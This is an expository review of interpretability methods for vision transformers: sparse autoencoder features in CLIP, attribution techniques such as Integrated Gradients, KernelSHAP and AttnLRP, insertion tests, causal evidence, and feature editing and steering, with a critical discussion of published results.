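If a token's role depends on the rest of the image, a small change in the surroundings should change the activation even when the patch stays the same. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this on three CLIP models in *Beyond Semantics*. They enlarged each image until it was one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then took one crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share most of their patches, pixel for pixel, but each shared patch has a different grid position and slightly different surroundings in each crop.

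They compared the class token's attention to the shared patches in the two crops using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attention in one map would have to move, on average, to match the other. The distance was between 1.3 and 2.5 patches for ordinary tokens, depending on the model, and between 4.4 and 5.4 for outliers. An outlier map consists of a few bright spots, so moving one spot changes it a lot, which may account for some of the gap. But the distance would be near zero if the spots stayed in place. Ro and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2 and two other families of vision transformer.

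They then applied the test to individual SAE features. For each feature j, they took the five images that activated it most, made the two crops of each, and scaled both activation maps to add up to one. The Contextual Dependency Score is the average distance between the maps, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid:

CDSⱼ = (1 / kD) Σₘ EMD(Mₘ₁, Mₘ₂), with D = (p − s)√2

Here k = 5 is the number of images, Mₘ₁ and Mₘ₂ are the two scaled maps for image m, EMD is the earth mover's distance, p is the number of patches along one side of the input, and s = 1 is the shift in patches. A feature that stays on the same dog's ear scores 0, and one that jumps between opposite corners scores close to 1.

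Most features had low scores, with smaller clusters higher up. For each model, Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the two groups and called the features above it high-CDS, or context-dependent. These were 29.5 per cent of the 24,576 features for CLIP-B/16, 14.9 per cent of the 32,768 for CLIP-L/14, and 31.9 per cent of the 32,768 for CLIP-L/14-336px, a version of L/14 for larger images. The thresholds were 0.14, 0.20 and 0.13 respectively, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. In all three models, the context-dependent features fired far more strongly on outlier tokens than on others.

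To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues rebuilt every patch token from one group's features, subtracted the result from the original token, and trained linear models on what was left. The table gives the models' accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs, the overlap between predicted and true regions when segmenting scenes, and the error in estimating depth.

| Model | Features removed | Classification (%) | Segmentation (%) | Depth error (lower is better) |
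|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | Context-dependent | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Stable | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | None | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | Context-dependent | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Stable | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | None | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| | Context-dependent | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Stable | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

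Removing the stable features roughly halved the segmentation score in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14 and cut it by more than a third in CLIP-L/14-336px. Removing the context-dependent features changed it by less than one point. We would expect this if only the stable features describe their own patches. The depth results are harder to interpret because the linear model also received the untouched class token, which could replace some of the lost information about the whole scene.

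Subtracting context-dependent features improved classification slightly, but this does not show that those features are useless. Subtraction cannot add information, so what was left must have been easier for a linear model to use. Ro and colleagues also reported the best of five training runs, so differences of half a point mean little.

CLIP-L/14-336px goes against the pattern. Removing its stable features raised classification accuracy from 80.69 to 82.89 per cent, which is higher than the accuracy after removing the context-dependent ones. Ro and colleagues suggest that context-dependent features become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. Results from their other model families partly support this, since removing stable features always hurt classification in those families but generally hurt larger models less. The groups are also less clearly separated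 in CLIP-L/14-336px, because its stable features fire more strongly on outliers than on ordinary tokens, while those in the other two CLIP models fire less strongly on outliers.

### Two meanings of "non-local"

The 14 per cent that Han and colleagues found does not confirm the 14.9 per cent for CLIP-L/14, because the two figures measure different things. Han and colleagues tested whether a feature fires away from its evidence, while Ro and colleagues tested whether it moves when the surroundings change. The two teams also used differently trained CLIP models, different layers and different kinds of SAE. Han and colleagues counted class-token features, which the Contextual Dependency Score cannot cover because it needs a map over patches.

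A feature can meet one definition without the other. Suppose a feature for aeroplanes always fires on the patch of sky just above the plane. Its activation would move with the plane and it would get a low Contextual Dependency Score, even though its evidence lies elsewhere. Another feature might fire on a dog's ear in one crop and on its tail in the other. Its score would be high, although it fires on the dog both times. The shift test is useful for screening because it needs no human judgement and can run on every patch feature in a model, but a feature can pass it and still have a misleading activation map.

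## How is a feature's activation traced back to the image?

To find the evidence behind a feature, researchers have to connect its activation to particular parts of the image. Han and colleagues, who counted the non-localised features in CLIP, did this with a method they call Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). CaFE relies on attribution, an older technique for explaining a model's answers. Attribution usually starts with the model's score for a category and estimates how much each part of the image contributed to it. CaFE does the same for the activation of a single SAE feature.

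The researcher first runs an image through the model and the SAE's encoder, and finds a token where the feature fires strongly. The activation at that token is the target. The attribution method then scores every patch for its contribution to the target, usually by working backwards through the encoder and the earlier layers of the transformer. The result is the feature's effective receptive field on that image:

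ERFₖ(I) = { (p, A(p | fₖ, I)) : p ∈ I }

Here I is the image, p is one of its patches, fₖ is the activation of feature k, and A(p | fₖ, I) is the score for patch p. A unit's ordinary receptive field is the part of the image that could influence it, and in a vision transformer that is the whole image. The effective receptive field is more useful because it attributes a feature's activation on one image to particular patches. It differs from image to image, and researchers name the feature by looking for what the high-scoring patches have in common.

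Others had already traced units inside a network. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023, also produces maps for individual concepts, but Kim and colleagues point out that it depends on the model's score for a category. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues traced the activation of single neurons in Phi-1.5, a language model. In the sentences that activated one neuron most, the words given the most credit for its activation were about cold. When they switched this neuron off and turned up one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic.

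### The "Despair" feature

In one of Han and colleagues' images, a CLIP feature fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, but its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills far from that patch. Han and colleagues report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and they named it "Despair". Someone reading only the activation map might have called it a floor feature or given up on naming it.

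The map supports only part of this description. It shows that the pills received credit for the activation in this image, but not whether the feature needs both the pills and the face. The obvious test is to paint out each one separately and measure the activation, but Han and colleagues do not report doing so. The feature's name has even less support, because pills and a frown could equally suggest illness or an overdose.

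Tracing can also correct a label when the activation is roughly in the right place. Han and colleagues found that a feature for roaring faces depended on the eyes and nose as well as an open mouth. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that fires in scenes with armoured knights. The activation map did not show whether the feature responded to the armour or to something else, but the effective receptive field was concentrated on the metal.

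### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

CaFE can use any attribution method that gives each patch a score, and the choice affects the map. The simplest option is the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. It needs only one forward pass and one backward pass.

The effect of a small change can be misleading, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, the pixels of a very clear dog could get little credit for a "dog" feature because making the dog slightly clearer would barely change the feature's activation.

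Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline that contains no evidence, such as a black image. It fades the image in from the baseline and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, x′ᵢ is its value in the baseline, F is the activation, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1. The pixels' scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the activation on the image and on the baseline. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value.

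The baseline can hide evidence because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline scores zero, whatever the model does with it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, the trapped air around a collapsed lung would get almost no direct credit, while a bright chest drain could get a lot. Other baselines include a blurred copy of the image, the average image, or random images from the training data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and recommend that researchers report them along with the map.

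### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP removes many patches at once and measures the effect on the activation. It estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are patches and the payoff is the activation. If the patches are added to a blank image one at a time, each one changes the activation by some amount. A patch's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of adding the patches.

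CLIP ViT-L/14 divides an image into 256 patches, which form about 10⁷⁷ different subsets, so nobody can compute the exact values by trying them all. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes the problem as choosing the numbers β that minimise

Σ_S w(S) × (β₀ + Σᵢ∈S βᵢ − v(S))²

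where S is a subset of the patches, v(S) is the activation when only those patches are visible, and βᵢ is the score of patch i. The sum leaves out the empty and the full set, which the solution has to match exactly. The weights w(S) are largest for subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the patches. With every subset included, the βᵢ are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses a random sample of subsets and gets an estimate.

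The method doesn't examine the model's internals, so it works for any architecture. But it requires running the model separately for each subset of patches, and an image with half its patches missing may be unlike any in the training data.

Even when computed exactly, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree about a feature like "Despair". Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a feature's activation is the smaller of the evidence for pills, which is 1, and the evidence for a frown, which is 3. As the image fades in from the baseline, the evidence for pills is always smaller, so only an increase in that evidence raises the activation. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the pills a score of 1 and the frown 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither raises the activation without the other. Sundararajan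 and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. For an auditor, the example shows that a patch with a score of 0 may still be necessary for the feature to fire.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the activation and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the image. These shares are called relevance. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to an output of 8, and the output has a relevance of 8, the inputs receive 6 and 2. In general, input i of a linear step receives

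Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

where wⱼᵢxᵢ is its contribution to output j, zⱼ is the value of that output, Rⱼ is the output's relevance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The principle behind the rule is conservation, meaning that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

A transformer also contains nonlinear steps, and AttnLRP, the version that Han and colleagues preferred, adds rules for them. If two tokens contribute 6 and 2 to an attention head's sum of 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2, as before. But each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a value, so AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two. For the first token, 3 goes to the value, which holds the information that the head copied, and 3 to the attention weight, which determined how much of it the head copied. If both received the full 6, the total relevance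 would double at every such step.

The half that goes to the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns the comparisons between queries and keys into those weights. Let zᵢ be the result of one comparison, sᵢ the resulting weight, and R(sᵢ) the relevance of that weight. The rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Suppose two tokens have comparison results of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has none, the rule passes only about 0.95 back to the inputs, and a constant term absorbs the other 3.05. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs shouldn't receive all of the relevance. Earlier versions forced all of it back to the inputs, which could make the scores extremely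 large. In one test on a language model, their scores reached about 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

Under the remaining rules, relevance passes unchanged through any function that acts on one number at a time, and through the rescaling before each step. Treating the rescaling like the softmax would let the constant term absorb about 99 per cent of the relevance.

Vision transformers need one more adjustment because large contributions often cancel out. If two inputs contribute 100 and −92 to an output of 8, the basic rule gives them relevance of 100 and −92, and over many layers such large numbers make the map noisy. The γ-rule gives more weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. With γ = 0.25, the two inputs receive about 30 and −22, which still add up to 8. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the γ values that worked best on their vision transformers, and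 warn that other models may need different ones. Han and colleagues do not state which values they used for CLIP.

The scores on an AttnLRP map may not add up to the feature's activation, because constant terms absorb some of the relevance. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions of LRP for transformers also overlook position information, which breaks conservation. A feature that responds to sky only near the top of an image may get part of its activation from the position embeddings, and a map of patches can't show this contribution.

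*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting can also give arbitrary results. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three inputs receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 in both cases, and setting any input to zero reduces it to zero. In experiments on BERT, a language model, a simpler version of the method that holds the attention weights fixed gave scores closer to the effect of removing one input at a time.

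### Cost and accuracy

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 ImageNet photographs, using category scores rather than SAE features. They gradually replaced each image's pixels with a baseline value and recorded how the category score changed, starting once with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant. A good map makes the score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves. Higher numbers in the table are better, and a random order gives 0.01. The results for three vision transformers begin in the third column.

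| Method | Cost of one map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 backward pass | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 backward passes | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 2,000 forward passes | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights and γ-rule | 1 backward pass | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with γ-rule | 1 backward pass | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

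AttnLRP did best on all three models and is among the methods that need the least computation. To map 100 features on ten images each, an auditor would need 1,000 backward passes with AttnLRP, 20,000 with Integrated Gradients at 20 steps, and two million forward passes with KernelSHAP. But AttnLRP needs more memory than methods that only run the model forwards, and searching for good values of γ takes a lot of computation.

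Some of its lead probably comes from tuning, because the team chose γ with the same kind of test that produced the scores, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP ran mostly on default settings. Without the γ-rule, LRP with fixed attention weights scored 2.53 on ViT-B/16, well below KernelSHAP. Fixing the attention weights made little difference when the γ-rule was used. The problem that You and colleagues found may therefore not change the ranking of patches much in a vision transformer, but it is a good reason not to read the patch scores as exact shares.

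### The insertion test

Han and colleagues used an insertion test to check whether an effective receptive field identifies the right patches. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured the feature's activation after each one. If the order is good, the first few patches restore most of the activation.

Suppose an image has four patches, showing a dog's head, its body and two pieces of wall. A "dog" feature has an activation of 8 on the full image. It fires most strongly on the wall tokens, so the activation map ranks the two pieces of wall first, then the head and the body. But the head has the highest attribution score, followed by the body and then the wall.

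| Patches added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, attribution order | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Activation, activation-map order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 23 for the attribution order and 7 for the activation-map order. Dividing by the largest possible area, 4 × 8 = 32, gives normalised areas of about 0.72 and 0.22.

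Han and colleagues ran the test on the same CLIP model and SAEs they had used to count non-localised features, with one SAE per layer trained on 500 million image patches from ImageNet. They compared the order given by the activation map with the orders given by four attribution methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and AttnLRP. The attribution orders restored the activation much faster than the activation map's order did across the layers, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution gave a modest improvement even for features that fire on their own evidence. Kim and colleagues, from the same group, report that attribution "generally" beat the activation map and that Integrated Gradients was a close second to AttnLRP.

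Integrated Gradients' second place is surprising because it did much worse than KernelSHAP in Achtibat and colleagues' test. The two tests used different targets and models, so a method's performance on category scores may not predict its performance on features. An auditor should run the insertion test on the features in question instead of relying on a published ranking.

The size of the advantage is hard to judge because Han and colleagues show the results as a graph and do not state the areas in the text, or how many images and features they tested. The activation map may also be a weak baseline. An SAE feature is usually inactive on most tokens, so after the first few patches the map provides little basis for ordering the rest. A fairer comparison might add patches near the active tokens next.

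The test itself also has a problem, since a few patches on a blank background are not a natural image. Sundararajan and colleagues could not tell whether a bad result in such tests came from the strange images, the model or the attribution method, so they chose to justify their method mathematically. An insertion test shows only which patches are enough to make a feature fire on a blank background, not which ones are necessary in the original image.

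Han and colleagues acknowledge that each map requires a forward and a backward pass, which takes substantial compute for a large model with many features. Their experiments also cover only one CLIP model.

### Tracing a feature to earlier features

Kim and colleagues extended the method in 2026 and renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, keeping the abbreviation. They describe the maps as "attributional evidence" and do not claim to have formally identified causes.

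They also point out that the way scores are combined can change which source seems more important. AttnLRP gives a token a separate score for each number in its vector, but a map needs a single score per patch. In their example, one source has scores of 1 and −1, and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the scores makes the second source more important (0.8 against 0), while adding their absolute values makes the first more important (2 against 0.8). For vision transformers, Kim and colleagues use the square root of the sum of the squared scores, which gives 1.41 and 0.57. This value is never negative, so a patch that suppresses the feature can look just like one that supports it.

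The larger addition is a way to trace a feature to earlier features instead of to patches. An effective receptive field, like any heat map, cannot distinguish a chest drain from trapped air in the same patches. Tracing the feature to an earlier one for thin bright tubes would help tell them apart.

Kim and colleagues call their method Interlayer Concept Attribution. It starts by writing the vectors of an earlier layer as sums of known directions, called concepts, each with a coefficient for how strongly it is present. It then runs only the part of the network between this layer and a later one, and measures how closely the resulting vectors x̃ᵢ point in the direction vₜ of a target concept:

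S = Σᵢ uᵢₜ × cos(x̃ᵢ, vₜ)

Here uᵢₜ is the strength of the target concept at place i, so places where the concept is strong count for more. Finally, an attribution method divides S among the coefficients of the earlier concepts. An earlier concept's influence on the target is the sum of its scores over the whole image. Repeating this for many pairs of concepts produces a graph that runs from simple colours and textures to parts of objects. For a photograph of a house finch, the graph connected an early concept for red to a later one for a bird's chest, although most of the image was grey.

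To choose the attribution method, they used an adapted insertion test and a deletion test, adding or removing earlier concepts in order of importance and measuring how well the later vectors still matched the target. Integrated Gradients did best on 100 ImageNet photographs. The match was sometimes better before all the concepts were present, because those that worked against the target were still missing.

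This test used a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer, and its concepts were the centres of clusters of similar vectors instead of SAE features. Kim and colleagues had tried SAEs, but in six of the eight layers they compared, the reconstruction error was between 1.25 and 1.90 times the length of the original vector. Replacing every vector with zeros would have done better, with an error of 1. They chose clusters because the errors in those layers were only 0.37 to 0.69. The large SAE errors suggest that these SAEs were poor, not that the approach cannot work with SAEs. Kim and colleagues also drew graphs for a large vision transformer, but they did not report the insertion and deletion tests for it. For SAE features in a vision transformer, the evidence for tracing back to patches is therefore much stronger than the evidence for tracing from one feature to another.

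## When does tracing a feature show what causes it?

A causes B if changing A, with everything else held fixed, changes B. So the spilled pills caused the "Despair" feature to fire if replacing them with bare floor, and leaving the rest of the picture alone, changes the feature's activation. A high score for the pills on an attribution map does not by itself show that this would happen.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and notes that it suits neural networks well. A researcher can run an image through a model twice with one thing changed, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if they hadn't taken it.

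*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they need. Observation can show that two things occur together, and intervention can show that changing one changes the other under the conditions tested. The most demanding claims concern a single case, such as whether this feature would have stayed inactive on this image if the pills had been absent. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often write as if it did.

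Researchers usually name a feature by observing which images activate it most. If most photographs of hens also show straw, a hen feature and a straw feature can have very similar top images. Either label would then predict fairly well when either feature fires.

Attribution falls between observation and intervention. Some attribution methods, such as KernelSHAP, intervene on the image. But attribution methods then reduce their measurements to one number per patch, so features with different causes can get the same numbers.

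### Both patches or either one

Suppose x and y each equal 1 when a particular patch is present and 0 when it is absent. One feature needs both patches, so its activation is xy. Another needs at least one of them, so its activation is x + y − xy. When both patches are present, both features have an activation of 1.

Integrated Gradients fades the two patches in together, so x and y both equal α along the way. The scores for x are

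both needed: ∫₀¹ y dα = ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

either suffices: ∫₀¹ (1 − y) dα = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 1/2

and y gets the same scores by symmetry. Shapley values agree. If the feature needs both patches, the one added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1. If either suffices, the one added first contributes 1 and the other 0. Each patch comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average is 1/2 in both cases. AttnLRP's rules also give 1/2 if the network computes these formulas exactly as written. In x + y − xy, for example, x receives 1 directly and loses 1/2 through the product.

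Removing one patch distinguishes the two features, because the activation xy falls to 0 while x + y − xy stays at 1. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) calls part of an image necessary if removing it changes the result, and sufficient if introducing it does. By these definitions, both patches are necessary for xy, while each is sufficient but not necessary for x + y − xy.

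The plain gradient distinguishes these two features at the full image, where it is 1 for xy and 0 for x + y − xy. But it is also 0 for a single indispensable patch whose effect has levelled off, so a zero gradient does not show that a patch is redundant.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods whose scores add up to the total change in the output, and whose scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties. For moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result doesn't show that they usually fail, and attribution did well in Han and colleagues' insertion tests. But even a map that looks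 good needs separate evidence that it reflects the model's behavior. The paper recommends defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

### Testing a feature that needs two cues

Han and colleagues claim that "Despair" needs both the pills and the frown. The table below lists this and three other possible explanations, using invented numbers for an activation of 8.

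| What activates the feature | Both visible | Pills only | Frown only | Neither | Shapley values (pills, frown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills and frown together | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| Either one | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| Each adds a part | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5, 3 |
| Pills alone | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8, 0 |

A map with equal scores for the pills and the frown fits the claim and the "either one" explanation equally well. Testing four versions of the photograph, with both items, only the pills, only the frown, and neither, would show which explanation is correct for that image. The same test would work for the roaring-face feature.

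Removing one object at a time can miss causes. If the pills and the frown are each enough to activate the feature, removing only one changes nothing, so each test on its own suggests that the removed object is not a cause. Mueller illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. The remedy is to remove causes together as well as separately, and to add each one where it was absent.

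Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy between the components of large language models, whose separate effects usually add up. It may be more common among image patches. A chest drain crosses many patches, so a feature can still detect the drain after one patch is erased. An auditor should therefore erase the whole drain.

The result also depends on what replaces the object. Covering a frowning face with a grey square removes the person as well as the frown, while replacing it with a calm face tests the effect of the frown alone. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture would show whether the feature simply responds to any edit.

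One photograph cannot show how the feature behaves in general. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. It measures necessity by how often changing one input alone changes the output, and sufficiency by how often the output stays the same when that input is held fixed and the others vary. For "Despair", a researcher could erase the pills from 50 photographs and count how often the feature stops activating, then add pills and a frown to 50 new scenes and count how often it activates.

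Showing that the first step in a causal chain affects the last requires testing the chain from end to end. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, an image patch can affect an early feature, and that feature can affect a later one, without the patch affecting the later one. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks. A graph of links between features therefore doesn't show that the pixels at one end affect the feature at the other.

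### What the insertion test shows

The insertion test is an intervention because it changes the image, but it tests only sufficiency. Testing necessity requires a deletion test, which removes patches from the full image. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining models that answer questions about images, therefore uses both tests.

The experiments that Han and colleagues describe only add patches, so they provide evidence of recovery but not of suppression. Their abstract, however, says that insertion tests confirm that their method better "recovers or suppresses" activations.

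The shape of an insertion curve can show more than the area under it. If a feature needs both of two patches, its activation goes 0, 0, 1 as the patches are added one at a time, and if either patch is enough, it goes 0, 1, 1. Averaging the areas over many images and features hides this difference.

*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) describes a spaniel's body as necessary for the model's answer and its head as sufficient. Taken strictly, these claims contradict each other, because if the head is enough, the body cannot be necessary. But tests can produce both results because the outcome can depend on the starting image. The head may be enough on a blank canvas but not in a photograph whose background suggests something else.

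The unnatural blank canvas can also bias comparisons between methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the insertion test favours attribution methods that return the image to something familiar in the fewest steps. A patch could therefore rank highly because it makes the canvas look more like a photograph, even if it matters little in the original. The paper also found that current fillings, including blurring, don't remove information without making the images unnatural, so they don't solve this problem.

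High scores are also weaker evidence when a method has been optimised for them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion tests. Such a network could learn to exploit the canvas, so its maps need a different test, such as realistic edits.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests necessity and sufficiency separately inside a vision-language model. It uses questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a plain grey one. To test necessity, it replaces chosen internal components during the run with the original image and checks whether the answer becomes wrong. To test sufficiency, it restores them during the run with the grey image and checks whether the right answer returns.

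CaFE's claims became more cautious when its name changed from "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored". In 2026, Kim and colleagues called the insertion test a "proxy" for sufficiency and left "interventional probes" to future work, although they still sometimes described pixels that "truly drive" a token. The 2025 paper relied on the same kind of insertion test, so the same caution also applies to its results.

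### Editing a feature and drawing the result

Researchers can also change the feature itself, for example by turning "Despair" up, and observe what follows. This tests what the rest of the system does with the feature, whereas erasing the pills tests what makes it fire. The results may differ, but knowing the feature's effects can help researchers choose between possible names for it.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use this approach for features that fire in the same place. In one example, two features fire on nearly the same regions of the same images, but one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. A map of patches can't separate them. Their method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI), changes one feature in the patch tokens and turns the result into a picture. The edit is

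x′ = x + (γ − 1) fₖ dₖ

where x is the original token, fₖ is the activation of feature k, and dₖ is its direction. Setting γ to 1 leaves the token unchanged, 0 removes the feature and 4 quadruples it. If the activation is 3, then γ = 4 adds 9 units of the direction. Because the edit starts from the original token rather than the SAE's approximation of it, the SAE's reconstruction error stays out of the result.

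The team edits only the patches that hold most of the feature's activation, just before the model's last layer. A separate network, trained to draw images from patch tokens, then produces the picture. For one bird feature, the images that activated it most suggested that it responds to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to a tail pose or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which supports the colour explanation.

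To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues set a prediction task. They chose 1,000 features for each combination of model and image collection, and five pairs of images for each feature. The images in a pair were very similar overall, but the feature was at least six times as strong in one as in the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, used an explanation of the feature to predict which image activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

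The explanations combined images that activate the feature strongly ("high"), images that activate it weakly ("low"), and versions of the high images with the feature turned down and up ("edits"). The vision models were DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (which, like CLIP, learned from images and text). The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Images | Model | High | High + edits | High + low | High + low + edits |
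|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| Birds (CUB) | DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

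Adding edits to the high and low images improved accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The gains are small, but their consistency suggests that most are real. Adding low images to the high ones, which requires no intervention, helped more in every case, by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

For DINOv3 on ImageNet, the edits reduced accuracy from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent, and from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent without the low images. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier, which could explain a small gain but not a loss. The SAE for this case had the largest reconstruction error of the four DINOv3 SAEs, so its directions may have been poorer, but nobody has tested this explanation.

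The team also fed the edited pictures back into the vision model to see whether the feature had changed as intended. Patch features moved in the right direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The picture from a single edit is therefore weak evidence of what a feature means. The errors may come from the SAE or from the network that draws the pictures, which might also add things that usually accompany the feature. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Concept-SAE* that when a feature mixes several concepts, it is hard to tell which one produced the effect.

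Features on the class token did better, at 87.0 per cent. The drawing network reads only patch tokens, so Gu and colleagues used attribution to find the patch features that support a class-token feature, then changed those. To check the attribution, they compared the effects of changing different patch features. Changing the top-ranked ones moved the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked ones. The top-ranked features also received larger edits, but their effect relative to edit size was still about ten times that of the random ones. This is better evidence for tracing one feature to another in a vision transformer than Kim and colleagues' graphs provide.

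Large internal effects can still be misleading. When the team instead pushed the patch tokens strongly and directly along the gradient, the target feature rose by 342.5 inside the model. But the image generated from the edited tokens had collapsed, and feeding it back into the model gave a target activation 18.5 lower than without the push.

### Asking a language model what it sees

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, replace the drawing network with a language model. They use vision-language models, in which a vision transformer passes its tokens to a language model that can describe the image. They show the system a plain white image, add one feature's direction to every token in a chosen layer, and ask for a description of the highlighted element:

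x′ = x + α dₖ

Here α sets the strength of the push. Since the image is blank, any specific content in the answer should come from the feature. The method needs no example images.

Descriptions were tested by generating images from them and measuring whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. This checks whether the described content is sufficient to activate the feature, but not whether it is necessary. In the middle layer of the vision transformer in Google's Gemma 3, descriptions produced by steering the model alone had an AUC of 0.675. Descriptions based on the five most activating images, with the active regions highlighted, reached 0.791. Steering the model while it looked at those five images did best, at 0.838. The three methods ranked the same in InternVL3-14B, another vision-language model, at 0.655, 0.775 and 0.833.

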